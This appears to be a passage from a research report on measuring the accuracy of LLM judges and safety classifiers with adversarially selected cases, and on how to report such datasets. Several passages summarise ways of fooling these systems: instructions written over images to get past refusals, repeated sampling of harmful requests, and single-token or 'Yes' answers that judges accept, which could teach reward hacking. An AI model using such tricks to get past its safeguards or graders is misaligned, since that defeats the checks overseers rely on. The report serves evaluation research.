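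ΔJ can be small even when a judge's error rates differ between models, because it adds the two error rates. In engineering, Mistral Large rejected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 64% of Gemma's, a difference well outside sampling error. It also passed a slightly larger share of Gemma's correct answers than of Qwen's. These differences partly cancel in ΔJ, but both inflate Gemma's corrected score. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem.

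Reusing error rates from an older version of the same product can be just as harmful. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of successive coding agents on 250 real software issues, using the issues' own tests as the standard. Estimates of the change between versions based on three judges' raw scores were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer version's score with the older version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points.

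Part of the reason is that the judges accepted more failed patches from stronger agents, even on the same issues. Correcting a newer agent's score with error rates from a weaker predecessor therefore counts some convincing failures as successes. J was also low. GPT-5 mini, for example, typically accepted 87% of the good patches and 66% of the bad ones, so the correction multiplied any mismatch in error rates by about five. The average error rose less, from 4.3 to 6.7 points, when Li reused one agent's error rates for another on a set of web-agent tasks with expert labels.

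### Labelling a sample of the answers themselves

The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of each model's answers on the test set. Each sample then contains the same kinds of cases as the test set, apart from chance differences.

Such a sample also allows other estimators. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the average difference between human and judge, and adds it to the judge's overall pass rate:

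estimated rate = judge's pass rate on the test set + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the labelled sample

If the judge passes 80% of all answers, and in a random sample of 200 it passes 160 while people pass 165, the estimate is 80% plus the 2.5-point difference, or 82.5%. PPI++ adds a weight that controls how much the judge's verdicts count. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to about zero and the estimate is roughly the average of the human labels. The formula that divides by J fails in this case because J is close to zero.

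Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard estimator can be. Even plain PPI is more precise than the correction formula unless the judge is perfect. They compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using human labels for a random 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons per pair of models. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for the correction formula. But averaging the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak did not visibly improve precision.

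Lee and colleagues defend their choice of formula by pointing out that PPI needs the same share of correct answers in both sets. If the calibration cases are natural but only half have correct answers, PPI gives 77.5% for the judge in the running example, while the correction formula still gives the true 82.4%. If those cases are also adversarial, PPI gives 70% and the correction formula gives 100%, so neither method gives the true figure. PPI++ doesn't solve the problem of sharing labels between models either. Fiedler shows that when the labels come from another model, setting the weight in PPI++ to remove the bias turns it into the correction formula.

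Labelling each model's own answers helped in Fiedler's tests but didn't fully solve the problem. Using each model's own error rates in the correction formula removed the confident reversal in biology, but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right with no more labels than the shared correction had used. It still overstated Gemma's lead by about 10 points, and its interval, 5.9 to 23.7, excluded the true value. Fiedler made only one random split of the questions, so an unlucky set of calibration cases may partly explain these errors.

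Another option is to estimate error rates separately for each stratum, such as short and long responses, and correct each stratum's pass rate before combining the rates. Lee and colleagues suggest this for future work. An adversarial calibration set could then supply the error rates for the adversarial part of a test set, provided that both contain the same kind of adversarial case. However, this method needs many labels. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues with 48 strata, the average error was still 7.7 points with 4,800 calibration labels.

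Labelling a random 12% of the target answers reduced the error in that simulation to about 2 points. The method, augmented inverse-probability weighting, predicts each human label from the judge's verdict and the features of the case, then uses the labelled sample to correct the predictions. An evaluator can also label suspicious cases more often than ordinary ones, as long as every case has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

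The judge may save little human work in close comparisons. Li found that when people label results from both versions on the same 80 coding tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrows the interval for the difference between the versions by only about 5%.

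## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases support claims of very different strength. Different people and models chose the test cases, and only some of the studies also measured naturally occurring ones.

| Case | Who or what selected the hard cases | Natural cases measured too? | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial filtering (Phang and colleagues) | Simple classifiers using a filter model's representations | The full test sets, which workers wrote | Filtering lowers scores and can reorder models |
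| LLMBar | People and models wrote misleading pairs, and ChatGPT's failures decided which ones stayed | Yes, 100 edited pairs | Some judges resist these misleading responses better than others |
| JudgeBench | GPT-4o's mixture of right and wrong answers | No | Some judges find the right answer to hard questions more often, if neither judge supplied the answers |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | StrongREJECT's flags | No, nobody labelled the cleared outputs | Four judges hardly separate real harm from StrongREJECT's false alarms |
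| Reward-model benchmarks | The benchmarks' builders, with misleading pairs in some parts | Yes, users' votes in PPE | A very low score warns of poor training results |
| Deployed safety classifiers | Red-teamers and models that wrote attacks | Yes, real traffic, mostly without labels | The classifiers stop most of the tested attacks and block few ordinary users |
| Statistical correction | Whoever builds the calibration set | Only if the calibration set is natural | The corrected pass rate is right if the judge's error rates match those on the test set |

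In the first four rows, a model's behaviour decided which cases entered the hard set. Phang et al. and LLMBar also report scores on broader sets, so readers can compare those with the hard-set scores. JudgeBench and the jailbreak audit have no score on a broader set.

An adversarial case can prove that a failure exists. It takes more evidence to show that a developer has fixed the failure, and progressively more to show that one judge is better than another, to measure a judge's general accuracy, and to show that no serious failure remains.

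### This failure exists

One correctly labeled case is enough to show that a model has a weakness, so no random sample is needed. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe a model that reads both text and images. It usually refused text requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions were written over an image.

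One lesson that Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from their work with Microsoft's AI red team is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark compares models on a common dataset, while a red team looks for new kinds of harm and for risks specific to one product. After finding a prompt that draws a harmful response, the team may still not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to do so again. Repeating the prompt partly answers this. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team made 50 images from each prompt, such as a secretary talking to a boss, and labelled them by hand. The resulting frequencies are for prompts the team wrote, and may differ for prompts users write.

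Microsoft's planning guide for red teams recommends a round of manual red teaming before systematic measurement. A Microsoft case study in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF AI Red Teaming* (2023) describes how examples from weekly red-team sprints became seeds for larger measurement datasets. Such a dataset can show how a model handles many variations of a known failure. But because the dataset grew out of failures, a model's overall score on it doesn't measure its general accuracy.

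Even a claim that a failure exists can be wrong, because the supposed failure may be acceptable behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts about political activities that an earlier jailbreak study had used as harmful requests. Under OpenAI's policy, answering was clearly prohibited for one prompt, borderline for seven and clearly allowed for two, so a model that answered those last two had not failed.

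The claim also applies only to the model that failed. In 2017, researchers altered the passages in SQuAD, a reading test, and the best system they studied scored 81 points on the original and 39 on one altered version. A 2019 model scored 89 and 69 on the same two versions. Bowman found that later papers still cited the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

### A known failure has been fixed

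A judge that now passes the cases it used to fail may have learned to handle only those cases. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found this problem in AI agents that drive a simulated car. They found fewer than 20 tracks that had caused crashes during training and could also occur in the test, and the finished agents drove all of them safely. On new random tracks, the median agent still crashed about once in 1,000 runs.

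Testing a fix therefore requires new cases of the same kind. It also requires ordinary cases, because a judge that rejected every answer would never accept a misleading one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports both checks. Some judges had accepted responses that contained no answer, such as a single colon or "Thought process:", up to 80% of the time. The repaired judges resisted these responses and still did well on standard tests.

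A fix can also create new weaknesses, so Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair. Microsoft used several such rounds on its Phi-3 models.

### Judge A handles this kind of case better than judge B

When a claim compares two judges, both have to see the same cases, and neither judge, nor a closely related model, should have helped select them. In JudgeBench, the ranking of two judges reversed depending on which one had written the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on pairs of GPT-4o's answers but lost to GPT-4o on pairs of Claude's own answers.

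The lead must also be too large for luck to explain easily. Suppose judge A scores 8 points higher than judge B on 100 cases, because only A was right on 14 of them and only B was right on 6. The other 80 cases don't help to separate the judges, because both were right or both were wrong. Two equally good judges who differed on 20 cases would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time.

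The two scores also have to measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of two jailbreak methods in which one succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%. The researchers had collected 392 responses to each request for the first method and counted the most promising one, but collected only one response for the second, which gave it far fewer chances to succeed.

Repeating a plain request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, using a setting that makes responses more varied, and at least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in a large earlier study had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate.

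A category of adversarial cases has to be narrow enough for a single score to describe a judge's accuracy on it. Google DeepMind's selected probe, for example, beat the two Gemini judges on known jailbreaks but not on attacks rewritten as stories.

### Judge A is the better judge overall

With w as the adversarial share of use, the difference in general accuracy between two judges is

overall lead = w × lead on adversarial cases + (1 − w) × lead on natural cases

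If 5% of use is adversarial, judge A's 10-point lead on adversarial cases adds half a point to its overall lead. Judge B would overtake it by being more than about 0.53 points better on natural cases (0.05 × 10 ÷ 0.95). NATURAL's 100 pairs are far too few to detect a difference that small.

A higher adversarial score shows that one judge is more accurate overall only when other evidence shows that it is at least about as accurate as the other judge on the remaining cases. This is often plausible when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but much less so when comparing two fine-tuned versions of one model or two prompts, such as PrePAIR and HREF on LLMBar.

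### General accuracy is X

An adversarial score by itself says almost nothing about this number. Suppose adversarial cases are 5% of use and the judge is right on 73% of them, about what GPT-4 scored on LLMBar with the plain prompt. The judge could be wrong on all the other cases or right on all of them, so

lowest possible general accuracy = 0.05 × 73% + 0.95 × 0% = 3.7%

highest possible general accuracy = 0.05 × 73% + 0.95 × 100% = 98.7%

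The range is 95 points wide whatever the adversarial score is. It would run from 5% to 100% with a perfect score, and from 0% to 95% with a score of zero. It would narrow to 10 points only if adversarial cases made up 90% of use.

Few people would believe the lower end of the range. If the judge does at least as well on natural cases as on adversarial ones, its general accuracy is between 73% and 98.7%. That assumption is reasonable for LLMBar, whose adversarial pairs are meant to be harder, and every judge in the earlier table of scores satisfied it. But it can fail, as when Google DeepMind's selected probe caught more of the experts' attack requests once known jailbreaks were added, perhaps because the jailbreaks are easy to recognise.

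Measuring accuracy on natural cases helps far more than making assumptions about it. GPT-4 scored 93.5% on the 100 pairs in NATURAL, give or take 5 points. This narrows the range from 95 points wide to about 10, between about 88% and 97%, though only for natural cases like the ones in LLMBar.

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make the comparison between them unfair, because its mix of false alarms and misses can differ from one model to the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, but a judge with 80% accuracy on both gives success rates of 60% and 46%.

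### Reweighting a hard sample

A test set with too many hard cases can still give an unbiased estimate of general accuracy if the tester knows how likely each case was to enter it. A case with a 1% chance of selection stands for 100 cases like it, and a case with a 20% chance stands for five. For a population of N cases, this gives

estimated accuracy = (1/N) × the sum of 1/(chance of selection) over the cases the judge got right

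Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. For example, a company might have 10,000 real cases, of which 9,000 look easy and 1,000 look suspicious. It gives each easy-looking case a 1% chance of being labeled and each suspicious one a 20% chance.

| Kind of case | In the population | Labelled | Judge right | Each one stands for | Estimated right in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
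| Easy-looking | 9,000 | 90 | 87 | 100 | 8,700 |
| Suspicious | 1,000 | 200 | 140 | 5 | 700 |

The judge was right on 227 of the 290 labelled cases, or 78.3%. The weighted estimate is 9,400 out of 10,000, or 94%, with a 95% interval of about 3.4 points either way. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 90 easy-looking cases, because one more mistake among them would lower the estimate by a point.

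Now suppose that the company labels only suspicious cases. Weighting can't correct for this, because the sample contains no easy-looking cases to weight. The company knows that the judge is right on about 700 of the 1,000 suspicious cases, but it knows nothing about the judge's accuracy on the other 9,000, so general accuracy could be anything from 7% to 97%.

Most filtered datasets are in this position, including those of LLMBar and the jailbreak audit. Cases written to fool a judge have a different problem, which is that they have no selection probability because the writer didn't draw them from a population. Keeping a small random share of the discarded cases would solve the problem for filtered datasets, but the resulting accuracy estimate would apply only to the pool of candidates, which may not resemble the cases the judge is used on.

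### No serious failure remains

A random sample can put an upper limit on a judge's estimated failure rate, but it can't show that the judge never fails. If a judge fails on a share p of cases, the chance that n independent random cases contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Someone who sees no failures in n random cases can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

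After 1,000 random cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, so a judge that handles a million cases a day could still fail on 3,000 of them. Showing that failures occur in fewer than one case in a million would take about three million random cases, each with a reliable label.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends using the rule of three for samples larger than 30 and asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to the labels used to test a judge, because if the people who check it notice only half of its failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

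The rule does not apply to n cases from a search. Cases that a red team wrote don't come from the target population, and they aren't independent, since people tend to try variations on an idea. A thousand versions of one jailbreak may amount to little more than a single trial. A failed search by one group also doesn't rule out success by another. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's prototype classifiers, but participants in a public test of a different version found one.

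A search that finds nothing can still be reassuring if it would probably have found a serious weakness had there been one. Suppose a developer thinks a judge has a 50% chance of having a serious weakness. If the search would find such a weakness 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 17% (0.1 ÷ 0.6). If it would find the weakness only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. One way to estimate the search's detection rate is to run it on judges with known weaknesses and count how often it finds them. The number of attempts alone isn't enough to determine that rate.

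Bullwinkel and colleagues doubt that technical means can guarantee an AI system's safety. They cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They therefore recommend making attacks so difficult that they are not worth the attacker's effort.

### Searches that also measure frequency

Random testing is a poor way to study rare failures. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, and the median one fell once in about 110,000 attempts. A random test would have needed more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, more than training had used.

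Their alternative uses importance sampling, in which a tester deliberately oversamples risky cases and then corrects for having done so. It works in five steps:

1. Train a predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often. For any starting condition, it outputs an estimated chance of failure, f.
2. Draw a starting condition at random from the real distribution.
3. Keep it with probability √f. Otherwise draw another.
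4. Run the agent from the conditions that were kept, and count each failure as 1/√f failures.
5. Divide the total by the number of runs, then multiply by the average of √f over many random starting conditions.

If the predictor gives 1% of the conditions a failure chance of 25% and the rest a chance of 0.01%, weighting conditions by the square root of those chances makes the risky ones about a third of the runs instead of 1%. The square root is used because the same starting condition can lead to success on one run and failure on the next, and this weighting gives the most precise estimate when the predictor is accurate.

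| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, using the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, using the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows show averages for the median agent. The last two show how many runs were needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time. Even with the predictor, estimating the humanoid's failure rate took about 450 times as many runs as finding one fall. A search for a failure needs to find only one kind, but an estimate has to cover every kind that contributes to the rate.

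As with reweighting, the estimate is unbiased only if every condition that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected. A very small chance is enough for that, but if the predictor badly underrates one kind of failure, most runs of the test will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk, although predictors trained on weaker agents tend to overrate failure.

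A developer could apply the method to a judge by drawing cases from real use and labelling a larger share of those that a low-compute predictor scores as risky. The search would then stay within the target population. Uesato and colleagues likewise excluded starting conditions that could not occur in the real distribution. An invented attack, however effective, can't be included in the estimate unless its probability in real use is known.

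Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often small language models would produce a particular word fragment on random input. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of these events. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produced the fragment and then reweighting them, gave the best estimates.

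The weakness of this approach is that it will probably return an estimate of zero if the search finds no failing input. Wu and Hilton therefore also tested methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and don't need an example of the failure. These methods beat random sampling but did worse than importance sampling.

More recent work mostly holds the request fixed and samples responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations to make harmful responses more likely. They then sampled from the altered model and weighted each response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

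They also showed that checking only one response per request can miss harmful responses that a model sometimes gives. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only the most likely response. With 10,000 random responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. "Harmful" here means that StrongREJECT flagged the response. With so many responses per request, even rare false alarms could account for part of these higher rates, and importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

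An estimate for one request also doesn't carry over to another. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) likewise estimates the failure probability for a fixed prompt, and distinguishes this from searching for prompts that cause failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one, and shift effort towards partial responses that seem to be leading to the failure. A developer would still need a representative sample of requests to turn any of these results into a failure rate in use.

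### Do hard cases measure ability or particular weaknesses?

Researchers who favor hard tests have a good statistical argument. Suppose two judges are right on every easy case, but on the 5% of cases that are hard, one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%. Their general accuracies are 99% and 98.5%. If each judge is tested on a separate random sample, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 7,700 ordinary cases per judge but only about 290 hard ones. Testing the easy cases adds work without helping to distinguish the judges, since both get them all right, and the judge that does better on the hard cases is also more accurate overall.

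Natural data has faults besides its cost. Bowman and Dahl point out that the questions people ask a product depend on what they think it can do. A natural test may therefore leave out requests that users will make once they trust the product more. Although Bowman and Dahl oppose adversarial filtering as the usual way to build benchmarks, they don't object to difficulty itself, since they want benchmarks that are much harder, much larger or both.

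They object to letting a model's failures define what is hard. The statistical argument works only if the 290 cases are a fair sample of everything that is hard in use, and if the judges are equally good on the rest. By design, a set of one model's failures meets neither condition. On this view, a hard test is a good check for the particular weaknesses it covers but a poor measure of ability.

The evidence favors the second view for close comparisons. Hard tests can usually distinguish strong judges from weak ones, but so can most other tests. Scores on LLMBar's adversarial pairs tracked consistency on easier pairs across thirteen judges of very different ability. But those scores were a poor guide to choosing a prompt, and among the better reward models, higher scores on hard benchmarks were not associated with better training results.

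A judge can also do fairly well on ordinary cases and fail very easy adversarial ones. *Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested thirteen judges, two of them simple text-matching programs, on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The judges compared each answer with reference answers and marked it correct or incorrect. The task was clear enough that individual people scored 0.96 against the human majority, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Against human verdicts, the three best judges scored 0.87 or 0.88, and Llama 2 70B scored 0.69.

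Thakur and colleagues then replaced every answer with "Yes", and in another test with "Sure". Some judges, notably Llama 2 70B, marked many of these as correct. Most judges did better when the answer repeated the question. The researchers suspect that an irrelevant answer leads a judge to mistake the reference answer for the one it should grade, but they didn't test this explanation.

Llama 2 70B's ordinary verdicts showed that it was lenient, but its agreement score partly hid this. Thakur and colleagues fitted a simple model in which a judge gives the right verdict with one probability and otherwise marks the answer correct with another. For Llama 2 70B, these probabilities were 0.66 and 0.99, which implies that it accepted nearly every correct answer but also about a third of the wrong ones (0.34 × 0.99). If 70% of the answers were correct, it would still agree with people about 90% of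 the time. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the leniency, though probably not that "Yes" was enough to trigger it.

Which of the two scores matters more depends on how the judge is used. Mistral 7B agreed with people even less than Llama 2 70B did (0.66), yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response reached 0.99. A judge's tendency to accept "Yes" as a correct answer hardly matters when it ranks models that are trying to answer trivia questions, because they will seldom give that answer. If the judge's verdicts are the reward in training, the same tendency could teach a model to answer "Yes" to everything.

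## How adversarial judge datasets should be labelled and reported

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, because the measured accuracy of a diagnostic test depends on which patients are in the study. They have estimated how much the choice of patients affects measured accuracy and agreed on what every study should report.

### Too narrow a range of patients

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many diagnostic tests had turned out to be worthless after promising early results. One reason was that studies had included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. One of their two examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA). An early study found raised CEA levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced bowel cancer and much lower levels in healthy people. According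 to Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, accuracy fell sharply in later studies, which included people with earlier cancers and people with other gut diseases. Doctors stopped using the test to diagnose bowel cancer or screen for it.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives an invented example of how this can mislead a doctor. A test has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity in a study that compares hospital patients who have a bacterial infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity in a study of the general population. If 10% of the people who see a family doctor about a cough or sore throat have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's.

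Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, measured such effects across 487 real studies. They compared studies of the same test that differed in design, using the diagnostic odds ratio to summarize accuracy. This ratio is the odds of a positive result for a sick person divided by the odds for a healthy one. The last column of the table shows what their results imply for a test whose sensitivity and specificity would both be 85% in a study without the design feature.

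| Design feature | Odds ratio multiplied by (95% interval) | 85% would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases compared with healthy people | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 93% |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 87% |
| Extra patients with features that can mislead the test | 1.0 (0.6–1.7) | 85% |
| Only some results verified | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) | 86% |
| Only patients already referred for the test | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) | 80% |

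The first estimate is very uncertain because only five studies had that design. But it agrees with a 1999 study by Lijmer and colleagues, whose results Rutjes and colleagues wanted to check on new data. In the earlier study, recruiting sick and healthy people separately tripled the odds ratio (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5), enough to make 85% look like 91%.

Adversarial selection usually has the opposite effect on a judge's score from comparing very sick people with healthy ones, because it removes the easy cases instead of the borderline ones. The nearest medical equivalent is studying only people whom doctors have already referred for the test, and this halves the odds ratio. Rutjes and colleagues suspect that obviously ill patients skip the test and that people who are probably well never get it, which would remove easy cases of both kinds.

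Including extra patients with features that can mislead the test had no measurable effect on average. This doesn't show that adversarial selection is harmless, because the interval is wide and features that can mislead a test often don't mislead it, whereas an adversarial filter keeps cases that a model got wrong.

### Verifying only some of the patients

Another problem with the jailbreak audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and one familiar to medical researchers, is that people labelled only the outputs that one judge had flagged. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes an extreme case, a study of 1,366 children who had all undergone surgery to remove the appendix. Pain in the lower right abdomen was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and 95% of those without it, so the symptom looked useless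 for diagnosis. This happened because surgeons rarely operate on a child without this pain, so the study left out most children who had neither the pain nor appendicitis. In the same way, the audit's labellers saw hardly any refusals.

Verifying mostly positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. These errors can cancel out in an odds ratio, which may be why Rutjes and colleagues found so little effect. Any report of a judge's accuracy should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately.

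Jaeschke and colleagues describe a remedy from a study of lung scans for blood clots. Doctors used angiograms to check directly for clots in 92% of patients with suspicious scans but only 69% of those with reassuring ones. For a year, the researchers then followed 150 untreated patients who had reassuring scans but no usable angiogram, and none developed signs of a clot. Adding these patients to the 480 whose angiograms showed no clot raises the scan's specificity from 52% to 63%. The equivalent for a judge is to label some of the outputs that the filter cleared.

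*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Formulas can correct for this bias, but *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports that they work badly when a test misses few cases.

### The STARD reporting standard

In 2003 a group of researchers and journal editors published the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD), a list of what every study of a diagnostic test should state. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, set out the current version, which has 30 items. The ones most relevant to adversarial datasets ask for

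- the intended use of the test,
- the criteria for including patients, and how, where and when the researchers found them,
- whether the patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series,
- how the researchers established the true diagnosis, and whether the people doing so knew the test result,
- a diagram showing how many patients dropped out at each step,
- how severe the disease was in the sick patients, and what else the others had,
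- a table of test results against true diagnoses, and
- accuracy estimates with their precision.

STARD requires enough information for readers to see how the sample differs from their own patients, but it doesn't require the sample to be representative. This approach suits adversarial datasets, which are unrepresentative on purpose.

The first version had a small effect. Bossuyt and colleagues cite an average gain of 1.4 reported items per study (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). The journal *Radiology* made reporting checklists mandatory in 2016. In *Has the quality of reporting improved...?*, Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) compared 39 of the journal's studies from 2015 with 27 from 2019. The median number of items reported rose only from 18.0 to 19.5 of the 29 scored.

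Some items improved much more. The share of studies with a flow diagram rose from 38% to 96%, and the share stating how the sample was drawn rose from 56% to 93%. But only 11% of the 2019 studies had the table of test results against true diagnoses, up from 5%, perhaps because editors notice a missing diagram more easily than a missing table.

The requirement may not explain all of the improvement. At *European Radiology*, which endorsed STARD without making it mandatory, the share of studies with a flow diagram also rose over the same period, from 21% to 50%, according to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting...?* Stahl and colleagues also did not assess study design, and better reporting doesn't prove that design improved.

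*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends STARD to AI systems that diagnose disease. Evaluating a judge of chatbot responses raises further questions, such as whether the judge helped produce the cases it grades.

### Proposals for AI datasets and evaluations

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every dataset come with a document, like the datasheet of an electronic component, covering the dataset's motivation, composition, collection and recommended uses. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), its questions include how the builders acquired the data and whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. Builders can describe an adversarial filter in their answer to the first question and warn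 against treating a judge's score on the dataset as general accuracy in their answer to the second.

Dataset builders often don't document how they selected their examples. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the section on uses was the most complete, while those on collection and processing were the least complete and often empty. These gaps are a nuisance in an ordinary dataset, but they make a score on an adversarial one impossible to interpret.

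A benchmark is valid if its score measures what its name implies. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviews 445 benchmarks and provides a checklist that covers how to define the ability tested, choose tasks and metrics, and interpret results. About half of the articles reviewed discussed validity. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review also found that 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever cases are easy to get. A builder can avoid convenience sampling and still select cases because a judge failed on them, so a question about how cases were selected has to cover both.

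*EvalSafetyGap* also separates reliability from validity. A benchmark can give the same score every time and still cover too little of the ability it is meant to test. Rerunning a judge on LLMBar's adversarial pairs checks reliability. Whether the score reflects the judge's behaviour in use is a question of what the survey calls predictive and ecological validity.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares responses to 500 difficult user requests. Four judges scored each response on five criteria and then gave an overall verdict. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, these scores left up to 90% of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. The paper advises benchmark builders to define narrower objectives, report uncertainty and limit a benchmark to areas where judges give valid verdicts. It lists the choice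 of questions among the design decisions that can undermine a benchmark, but its tests examine whether judges follow the rubric, not how the questions were chosen.

The most specific proposal for judges is a seven-item checklist that Fiedler published in May 2026. It asks researchers to

1. name the quantity they are estimating and any correction they applied,
2. treat the score of one model and the comparison of two as separate tasks,
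3. describe the calibration design, including the number of cases and whether several models share them,
4. give confidence intervals and state which sources of randomness they cover,
5. report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index (J),
6. report the difference in J between models when comparing them, and
7. weaken the claim when these figures look bad.

None of the seven checklist items covers how the researchers selected the calibration cases. Fiedler mentions under limitations that corrections depend on a representative calibration set, and that the proposed diagnostics would not detect a mismatch between calibration and test responses. A developer could therefore complete the checklist with an adversarial calibration set and still report a badly wrong pass rate.

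### A label with eleven fields

A short label could fill this gap. Six of its fields adapt items from STARD or Fiedler's checklist, and the other five have no direct counterpart in either.

The label starts with the **intended claim** because the claim determines how many of the other fields matter. Comparing two judges depends on more of them than proving a single failure does.

The **origin of the cases** and the **selection rule** need separate fields because writing and filtering affect scores differently. In the comparison by Kaushik and colleagues, filtering lowered BERT's score far more than adversarial writing did. The **number discarded** should be reported with the rule. If a filter removed 50 of 1,000 candidates, the remaining set is still close to the original pool, but if it removed 950, the judge was scored on a small and unusual part of that pool. Counting discarded pairs by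 step and reason, as in a STARD flow diagram, would also distinguish those removed for being too easy from those removed for bad labels.

This report proposes that dataset papers state the exact version and date of any model used to filter examples. Two 2023 versions of ChatGPT differed by 64 points on one filtered set of pairs, so the name "ChatGPT" alone is not enough.

Dataset builders should report who made the gold labels, whether those labellers could see a judge's verdict, and how often they agreed. The agreement figure must come from the cases left after filtering, because the figure for the full set can be much higher. On MNLI, filtering lowered individual annotators' agreement with the gold label from 88.5% to as little as 73.2%.

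Reports should give **class balance** as counts, not only as percentages. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attached its two percentages to the wrong classes, and the counts revealed the mistake. Reports should also give the **chance level under the scoring rule** (new), including the score of a judge that always gives the same answer. A judge that guesses separately for each order of the two responses scores 25% on JudgeBench, and one that flags everything scores 50% on the audit's balanced subset.

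Reporting results by stratum, with uncertainty intervals, lets readers apply their own weights. If the builders also publish an overall score, they should state how they weighted the strata. Researchers have reported three different figures for the same GPT-4 judge on LLMBar because they averaged the benchmark's parts in different ways.

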